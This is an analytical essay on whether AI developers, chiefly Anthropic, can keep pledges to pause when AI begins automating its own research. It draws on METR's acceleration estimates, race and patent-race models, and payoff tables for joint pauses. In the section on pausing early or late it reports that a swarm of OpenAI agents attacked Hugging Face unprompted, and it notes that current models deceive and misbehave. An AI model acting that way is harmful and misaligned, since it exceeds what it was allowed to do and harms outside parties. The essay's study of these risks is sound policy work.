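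At present AI does only part of the research, which weakens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the return on research effort by how much that effort grows when models improve and by how much models improve when algorithms do. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. They put the return at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. On their figures, algorithms have to become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point, and at a return of 1 that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. Each point must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive to supply the extra effort needed for the next.

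Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Sixteen successive increases of 9 per cent multiply to a factor of about four, which matches the gain Anthropic's staff have since reported from using Claude. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

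That conclusion depends heavily on the return. The same paper lists a newer estimate, by Anson Ho, that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and each point would need to add only about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. The loop may also be weaker than the calculation suggests, because the staff probably overestimated their fourfold gain and research inputs may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Developers could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and running their own models.

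### Signs of a speed-up

The cost of a pause can rise without a self-sustaining loop. In the example with earnings of 100, the cost rose from 50 to 125 because the pace had doubled once. Anthropic's pace may already have doubled.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on a small team's eleven-week examination of the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

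These figures are newer than Anthropic's finding that it had not reached the doubling. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company still held this view in its August risk report. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's safety documents for two other models had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more for one and about 1.7 for the other. The first estimate was only six weeks older than METR's report.

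The measurement is less solid than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other developers' models. The measurement also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the result on trust.

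It is harder still to say how much of the speed-up AI itself has caused. METR tentatively estimates about 80 per cent. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while even if people do all the research.

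Another possible cause of the speed-up is the computing power for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour on the same chips yields 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times the progress. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers had become several times as productive would give them more chips to match. Once he allows for those chips, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

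His objection matters a great deal for forecasts, because chips take longer to obtain than software, but it matters less for a pledge. A developer deciding whether to pause compares the total gain from continuing, minus the cost of chips, with the gain from stopping. On Tadepalli's account, AI and chips make each other more valuable, so a developer with plenty of both has more to lose from a pause.

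Bottlenecks would weaken the case for a growing G. Cunningham and colleagues show why a speed-up could stop abruptly. If training a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half, and further improvements to that process can do little more. Progress would come in a spurt, and G would peak during the spurt and then fall. Some algorithms may also work only at large scale, in which case better software is of little use until the developer has more chips. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would limit progress in the next 12 months, but its view had "changed several times" as it received more data.

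The most recent self-reports may point to a stronger loop than the 9 per cent estimate. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 per cent a point, productivity takes five points to double, so if the new model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, the reported gain would exceed the 15 per cent bar. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their own productivity is only one input to research, so I would treat the 12 only as a sign of direction.

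### What the developer captures and what it knows

Developers probably capture only a small part of the value that AI creates. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers value chatbots at far more than the companies earn from them. G can still be large, because it depends on how much the developer's own income would grow, and AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But capturing so little of the value means that a developer ignores most of the benefits of continuing as well as most of the harm.

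Faster research may also bring in less money than one might expect. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that most customers pay for. They think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. Models would then improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and more slowly at everything else. G would still rise, but by less than the pace of research would.

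Secrecy helps a developer keep what it gains. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the causes of the speed-up commercially sensitive and said that publishing them might give others a roadmap. He also cited safety, but a company has little reason to guard a method that gives it no advantage. The models behind the latest gains are also unreleased. A pledge that delayed only the release of models would let the developer keep using them for research, so the developer would give up much less than if it had pledged to stop developing them.

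Leaders deciding whether to pause know more than outsiders about the gain from continuing, but not a great deal. Anthropic's researchers, like METR's, were very unsure how to interpret the data. Even so, a chief executive who expects a doubling will be as reluctant to pause as one who has measured it.

A developer that did not expect G to rise could fairly cite new information as a reason to weaken its pledge. Some people were surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic would find this excuse harder to use, because McCandlish said that the company began the work with METR earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate". So Anthropic expected at least some rise in G well before November, though this doesn't show that it expected one when it first wrote its policy in 2023.

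### Small steps towards the threshold

Most measures show automated research building up unevenly over a year or two, whereas a pledge with a threshold treats it as arriving all at once. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's index, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The other measures in this table are from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's survey of its own progress, published in June, except for the newer estimate of staff output, which METR collected.

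| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | The company rates its own work |
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Counts lines, whatever their importance |
| Speed-up Claude achieves on code that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | People set the goal and the test |
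| Claude's proposed next step in a research session beats the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Covers only cases where the researcher took a detour; about 20% where the researcher had chosen well |
| Staff estimate of own output with AI | About 4 times (March 2026) | About 12 times (autumn 2026) | Self-reports, from different groups |

Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. OpenAI similarly said in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of a few days while people still set the priorities. It aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

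Much of the speed-up has therefore come before full automation. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that this could happen. In November it found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic reported that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from this that researchers' total output must have more than doubled. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

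There is still reason to expect the largest gains near the end. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much the whole can speed up, and says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. In the table below, AI does a given share of the research labour instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The middle column gives the speed-up in labour, and the last column gives the resulting progress on the same chips, using Greenblatt's model.

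| Share of labour that AI does instantly | Speed-up in labour | Speed-up in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 100 | 12.6 |

The table is only an illustration, since AI takes time to do its work and people still supervise the work that Claude "leads". But it shows how the gain from AI's ability can rise steeply even when the ability itself rises smoothly. Automating the first half of the work speeds up progress by half, while going from 90 to 99 per cent more than triples the speed already reached. The second premise is right about where the steepest gains are, provided that chips don't become a tighter limit than Greenblatt's model allows. It is wrong if it means that developers feel little temptation to continue before the threshold.

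A pledge can be harder to keep when the gain from continuing comes in small steps. In the worked example, the developer faced a single decision, in which continuing was worth 45 before subtracting the 10 it lost for breaking its word. Suppose instead that the 45 comes in fifteen monthly steps worth 3 each. If outsiders treated each step as a breach, the developer would lose 10 to gain 3, so it would not take even the first step. But few employees will resign because a new model is slightly better at research than the last one. Since no single step is an obvious breach, the developer loses almost nothing at each one, so it takes all fifteen and gains the whole 45.

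A numerical threshold is meant to solve this problem by making one step decisive, but it works only if people can tell when the developer has taken that step. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of pace, and plausible estimates of its current pace run from 1.1 to 3 times the old one. METR was already less sure than Anthropic that the July models were below the threshold. With evidence like this, a developer could defend any of several dates for crossing it, and would have a reason to choose a late one. Anthropic's declaration in November, made when METR's best estimate was still just under 2, counts in its favour, though it burdened the company far less than a pause would have.

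### Pausing early or late

If the temptation to continue grows over time, the simplest remedy is to pause early. Yet many people who take the dangers seriously would rather wait. In 2023 and 2024, the well-known AI safety writers Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Holden Karnofsky defended conditional commitments to pause. Dickens (2026), who disagrees with waiting, gives two common reasons for it in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. Supporters of waiting argue that AI won't be catastrophically dangerous before it reaches roughly human level, and that AI of that level will help with safety research.

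In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slowing AI development, not halting it. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

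This argument concerns D, the harm that continuing would add and that a developer avoids by pausing. A pause that teaches the developer nothing avoids very little harm, because it would face the same danger when it resumed. On Amodei's account, D was therefore tiny in 2023 and is much larger now. People near the threshold also have better evidence of the danger. Amodei became convinced of the need to slow down partly because of an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

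Some evidence suggests that AI can do useful safety research. Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

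Dickens accepts that AI will speed up safety work, but expects it to speed up capabilities work more, because capabilities are easier to measure and AI does best at what is easy to measure. The agents' success on a problem with a clear score fits his view and Amodei's equally well. Developers also choose how much of AI's help goes to safety. Mint reported that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work.

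Dickens's other objections are about whether a late pause would happen. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies and their lobbyists would fight to continue. Small groups could do in secret what once took a team of PhDs, so a pause would be harder to enforce. And a developer would have to choose between a certain loss from pausing and an uncertain catastrophe from continuing, under heavy pressure to believe that the catastrophe is unlikely. The last point bears directly on D, since a board acts on the risk it perceives, and mounting evidence of danger may not change its decision if the directors discount it.

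The two sides disagree about whether G or D rises faster. With G at 60 and a cost of breaking of 10, the hypothetical developer will pause at the threshold only if it believes D is at least 50. If incidents and better research raise its estimate that far, Amodei's side is right, and a late pause will happen and accomplish much more than an early one would have. If the estimate stays at 15, Dickens is right, and the developer could only have paused early.

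The late pause can still be better for the public. In the example the developer bore a twentieth of the harm. Its D was 2 two years before the threshold, so an early pause would avoid harm of 40 to the world, while a late pause, with a D of 15, would avoid 300. Suppose a developer can pause only once, because its lead over rivals is short, and that it would certainly carry out the early pause. Leaving aside what the public loses by waiting for better AI, the late pause is worth more if the chance that it happens is above about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent should prefer the early pause, even if they agree with Amodei about everything else.

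Dickens offers one reason to think the chance could be higher. Most people already dislike AI, and if it starts to take their jobs, they may demand a pause strongly enough to outweigh the commercial pressure. Public anger would then give developers a stronger reason to pause at about the time when they gain most from continuing. But that anger may come too late. If AI speeds up narrow abilities first, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, a developer could pass the threshold while most people outside software and mathematics still have their jobs.

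## Do close rivals make a lone pause pointless?

Public anger would put pressure on every developer at once, but a developer that pauses alone has to consider what the others will do in the meantime. Many people in the industry believe this makes a lone pause pointless.

Rivals change two quantities in the worked example. They raise G, the gain from continuing, because a developer that stops can lose customers, staff and its place at the front as well as time. They can also lower D, the harm that pausing avoids, because a rival may create much the same danger a few months later.

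Suppose the G of 60 is made up of 20 for the delay itself and 40 for losing first place. The developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. If the lead is longer than the pause, the developer gives up only the 20 by pausing, so continuing is worth 20 − 15 − 10 = −5 and it keeps its pledge. If the lead is shorter, continuing is worth 60 − 15 − 10 = 35 and it breaks its pledge.

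If the developer again has a long lead, but a rival will build an equally dangerous system whatever happens, pausing spares the developer only 5 of its 15. Continuing is then worth 20 − 5 − 10 = 5, so the developer breaks its pledge even though nobody would have overtaken it.

### Races between close rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals the care it took. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's safe win is worth between 0 and 1, with a lower value the more the teams hate losing to each other.

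Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and the other's at 0.5, and a team's level of care is the probability that its win is safe. If the leader chooses care of 0.4, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.3. That is worth almost 0.3 to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower undercuts. To prevent this, the leader must lower its care to 0.2, where both options are worth 0.1 to the follower. The probability of disaster is then 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.4 the leader can choose care of 0.8 without being undercut, and with a lead of 0.5 it can be as careful as possible.

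In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, more teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about who is ahead, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. The model doesn't include pledges, since each team chooses how careful to be only once and the winner takes everything. But it explains why a developer with a narrow lead feels that it can't risk being cautious.

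Economists who studied patent races found something similar. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) showed that a firm even slightly behind may give up if it has no way of jumping ahead, but that competition stays fierce if it does. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. AI developers can jump ahead, for example by finding a new training method, so close rivals are unlikely to give up. If the leader pauses, the gap narrows, and on these results its rival may work harder, so the lead would run out sooner than the rival's earlier pace suggested.

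Another difficulty arises when the balance of power is about to change. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why states sometimes fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. A state that is about to become much stronger can't commit to not using its strength later, so its opponent may prefer to act now. Settlements fail when the coming shift is large compared with what the two sides would save by not fighting. Automated research could produce such a shift between developers. A developer about to cross the threshold can promise its rivals that it will hold back afterwards, but that promise is time-inconsistent too, and a rival that realises this has a reason to hurry.

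### How long a leader could stop

Unlike these models, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how many months a leader could safely pause. It considers two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is close to the threshold in most pledges. It ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause.

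The follower advances through its own research and by adopting the leader's methods (diffusion). Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. When the leader stops, the follower gains quickly at first, then slows because it has less left to copy. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag (the time since the leader was where the follower is now).

The 12 months is an assumption. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and set the rate of diffusion so that the model reproduced them. With this setting, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. A follower that reached the same initial speed through its own research alone would catch up in 6 months, and one with the leader's computing power would do so in 4.4 months.

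American rivals are much more like that last follower than the first, and they are closer together. For a developer whose nearest rival is three months behind and has equal computing power, the same growth assumptions give about two and a half months.

Gan also calculates the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. It is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, and 27 per cent if both pause for 12 months. In Gan's model, a lone pause by the leader therefore reduces the risk nearly as much as a joint one while the lead lasts.

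That result depends on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from both, for instance by building defences. A joint pause of 24 months brings the risk down to 7 per cent under this assumption, but leaves it at 79 per cent otherwise, because the follower still has to go through the dangerous stretch afterwards. Anyone who doubts that the winner could protect everybody else has little reason to rely on the 29 per cent figure.

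The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. A monthly cap on risk, which slows the leader mostly towards the end, raises the world's risk in this model from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up just when both countries' systems are most dangerous. A leader that can pause only once should therefore do so near the threshold rather than long after it.

A leader that loses first place can also regain it. If the leader waits three years while the follower races, the follower passes it. But the follower then has nobody to copy and moves at about an eighth of the speed the leader could reach at the same level. When the leader resumes, it still finishes first, in month 39.6. A follower with more computing power of its own would be much harder to pass again, so this result offers little reassurance to an American company worried about another American company.

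### Whether a year would be enough

A lead is only useful if the developer can do something with the time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator could promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a cap and delay no milestone by more than 12 months. The delay limit stands in for the lead, and the model contains no rival. Both papers use the AI Futures Project's figures, so they don't confirm each other.

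Without any safety research, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months if they used every available chip, so the work would take at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run 12 months late, which leaves 30 months in all. The two promises are therefore compatible if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed in the model. If it were only half as productive, the work would take at least 34 months or so, and no plan could keep both promises.

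Gan describes one plan that comes close to this limit. The developer spends the whole 12-month lead on safety at the threshold, then repeats its original path of development. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so repeating the path takes an eighth of its chips instead of half, and most of the rest can go to safety. The plan works if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent in the model's standard full-speed case. Customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

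Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan inferred a figure from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, and assumed that such rules would do as much good as a 12-month pause. Gan also mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think a year would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes on the group's behalf that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown" and that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The group doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. But Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

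Part of the difference is that "greatly reduce" and "very small" are different targets. Gan's equation for a pause at the threshold gives 40 per cent after 12 months. Reaching 5 per cent takes about 47 months if safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of the chips, which is close to what Lifland expects, and about 15 months if the developer moves all its chips to safety. So on these assumptions a leader could nearly reach 5 per cent alone, but only by giving up almost everything else it does with its chips.

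A pause that is too short to make AI safe can still be worth taking. In Gan's scenario, 12 months at the usual level of safety work nearly halves the risk. Lifland's argument shows that the leader can't make AI safe by itself, which is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't show that the first year of a pause would be wasted.

### Are rivals closest at the threshold?

Close rivals weaken a pledge over time only if they are closer when the pledge falls due than when the developer made it.

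American developers are certainly close to one another. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September, and nine weeks later Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold. The two companies were measuring different things, but they seem to be approaching automated research at about the same time.

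Chinese developers are further behind. Amodei puts the gap at no more than 6 to 12 months most of the time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average lag of about seven months, which Epoch AI calculated from public release dates. The article suggests adding two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. The most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese, so open-weight models probably lag by at least as much.

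Without help from American models, the Chinese lag would be even longer. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculates that the top American labs' 16-fold advantage in computing power should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimated in November 2025 that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years.

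These figures are snapshots and averages, so they can't show whether the gaps are shrinking. There is a reasonable case that automated research will widen them, because the leader can use its best models to speed up its own research while keeping them from followers. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data available for distillation by 90 to 99 per cent.

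Followers can learn from a leading model even when its developer hides its full reasoning. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software on a customer's own machine, the customer can see each step, and a rival can use those steps to improve its own model's coding, the ability that matters most for automating research.

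In a simpler version of Gan's first model, with constant speeds, the lead eventually stops growing because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. If the follower closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, its lag settles at no more than about nine months, however fast the leader goes. If the leader halves the leakage, that limit rises to about 19 months.

The time for which the leader could safely pause has more room to grow. In the same version of the model, each doubling of the leader's speed eventually adds about six and a half months to that time, because the follower would have more progress to make on its own. This assumes that the follower's research doesn't speed up too, which is doubtful for an American rival a few months from the same threshold.

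American developers were already close, and the gap to China may widen, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that rivals draw closer as the threshold approaches. But the prospect of a wider lead can also weaken a pledge. A developer that expects a longer lead next year has a reason to continue now and pause then, and next year it can use the same reason to delay again.

How much lead a pause uses up also depends on what the developer stops. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model's initial training "very substantial" given these gaps. Lifland estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. A rule that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a better model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months, again on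 the AI Futures Project's figures. Measures like these reduce a developer's lead much less than a full stop would, but they also gain correspondingly little time.

### "If we stop, others go on"

Developers most often defend continuing by pointing to their rivals. In *Who Can Say No?*, D. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give the usual form of the argument, which is that a company that stops alone could throw away years of work and fall behind its competitors without making anybody safer. Governments reason the same way about countries. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports President Trump's version, "whoever wins AI wins".

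The argument that close rivals make a lone pause pointless is sound under fairly specific conditions. Rivals must be about to build equally dangerous systems whether or not the developer pauses. The danger must come mainly from the first such system, so that a pause changes only who builds it. And the rivals must be no more careful than the developer that pauses. Three evenly matched companies with their own chips and similar safety practices would come close to meeting all of these conditions.

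If each company's systems pose a separate risk, one company's pause reduces the total risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 27 per cent. If one pauses while the other two continue, that chance falls to 19 per cent.

Followers also don't always keep their speed when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead, although limits on computing power would use up part of that lead. This effect is much weaker between two American companies with similar resources.

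Anthropic stresses the condition about careful rivals. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a responsible practice once it helps Anthropic recruit staff. He believes this works better from first place, so a careful company that falls behind loses some of its influence over the others. But he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from further back, and he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Every developer can think of itself as the careful one. To check this, an outsider would need evidence about how the company's safeguards compare with its rivals', and developers currently mostly judge their own.

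The argument has an odd feature, which is that every developer can use it at once. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. Gan's first paper gives illustrative payoffs for two countries in that position, before they pay for any monitoring:

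| | Follower pauses | Follower continues |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader continues | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Each country does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1.0, when they could have had 2.5 if both had paused. Each can truthfully say that pausing alone would leave it worse off, but this is true partly because the other reasons the same way. The argument explains why developers continue, but it is also a strong reason to seek a joint pause rather than be content with the result. A developer that uses the argument while opposing every joint arrangement deserves suspicion.

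### Promises that depend on every rival

A pledge to stop if the others stop is the natural answer to this dilemma. If the leader is certain to match the follower, the follower can no longer get 3.2. Its only options are a joint pause worth 2.5 and a race worth 1.0, so it pauses. If the follower refuses, the leader loses nothing by having made the promise.

All this depends on the leader noticing what the follower does and reacting in time. Suppose both have agreed to pause and the follower secretly continues. In Gan's model, the two countries pay for monitoring, and a country that discovers cheating resumes development, returning both to the race. The follower gets 3.2 if it goes unnoticed for long enough, 1.0 if it doesn't, and 2.5 if it keeps to the agreement. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is therefore just enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

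Deterrence becomes harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips while their models stay the same, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster, leaving monitors less time to find it.

| Months into the joint pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
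| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile shortly after month 18. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32, and if monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would sign. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The shrinking time to react doesn't depend on those choices. Unlike in Powell's problem, the visible gap between the two countries never changes, so nobody can see the danger by comparing the countries' models.

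Closely matched rivals have more trouble agreeing to pause. At the baseline monitoring cost, an agreement with a follower that is six months behind but has equal computing power can't begin, though it becomes possible at half that cost. If the two are exactly level, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. These conditions apply to American companies, so a conditional pledge between them would need cheap, fast checks from the start.

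The payoffs also show a weakness in clauses that excuse a developer from pausing while its rivals continue. A country gains 0.4 by racing if its rival is racing (1.0 instead of 0.6), but 0.7 if its rival has stopped (3.2 instead of 2.5). In this example, the temptation to race is larger when the condition for pausing is met. A developer whose rivals have all stopped still needs a reason to stop, and the clause doesn't provide one.

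Requiring every rival to stop makes a pause even less likely. If four rivals each have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only about 41 per cent. A developer could make its promise more useful by counting only the rivals that could overtake it during the pause. It could also promise a short unconditional pause, within its lead, and make only a longer one depend on the others. On the figures above, the unconditional pause would last a couple of months for an American company with a rival three months behind.

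The AI Futures Project recommends a bolder version of this for the United States. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American developers would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. China might refuse or use the time to catch up. But if the American lead is anything like Gan's 12 months, there would be time for several months of talks before America had to decide whether to resume.

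## Does money already committed make stopping harder?

Investors and suppliers have committed enormous sums to frontier developers, and some critics think the money alone rules out a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that this capital "bets on speed" and "will not let the companies slow down". They cite an estimate from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which covers the computing deals Anthropic had signed by August 2026.

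According to standard economics, money already spent should make no difference. It is a sunk cost, which the developer can't recover whether it pauses or continues. In the worked example, continuing was worth G − D − B = 35 at the threshold, and none of those three quantities includes past spending. A developer that had spent 500 to reach the threshold would face the same choice as one that had spent 5.

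Past investment can still make stopping harder in three ways. The developer may have little left to pay before it reaches its goal, it may owe payments that continue during a pause, or its leaders may persist to justify what they have already done. Only the last of these is the sunk-cost fallacy.

### Little left to pay

Suppose a developer has to spend 100 in total on a project that will then bring in 120. At the outset, going ahead is worth 20. Once the developer has spent 90, finishing costs only 10 more and still brings in 120, so going ahead is worth 110. Keeping a pledge to stop would therefore mean giving up 20 at the start but 110 by this point, even if the developer isn't trying to recover the 90 it has already spent.

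Automated AI research fits this pattern only partly, because spending has been growing. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company's stock-market filing of 10 November lists another $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Nobody knows how much developers still have to spend before AI can do the research itself. A developer that expects to need one more generation of models is much closer to the end of its spending than one that expects to need five.

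Anthropic has spent far less than it has promised to spend. The same filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 35 times its computing costs since the start of 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that at the end of June the company still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141 billion it had ever raised. If money makes it hard for Anthropic to stop, the main reason must be the payments it has yet to make.

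### Payments that continue during a pause

A payment that the developer must make whatever it does is a sunk cost too, even if it falls due next year. But signing the contract raises the gain from continuing. Suppose the G of 60 in the worked example consists of 100 in extra income minus 40 for computing. If the developer can hand back the chips when it pauses, it saves the 40, and G is 60. If it has to pay for them anyway, it saves nothing, and G is 100. Continuing is then worth 100 − 15 − 10 = 75 instead of 35. The contract therefore makes the pledge harder to keep, which is the opposite of what a commitment device does.

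The developer can reduce this effect by using the chips for something else during the pause. If it earns 30 by serving more customers with them, G falls back to 70.

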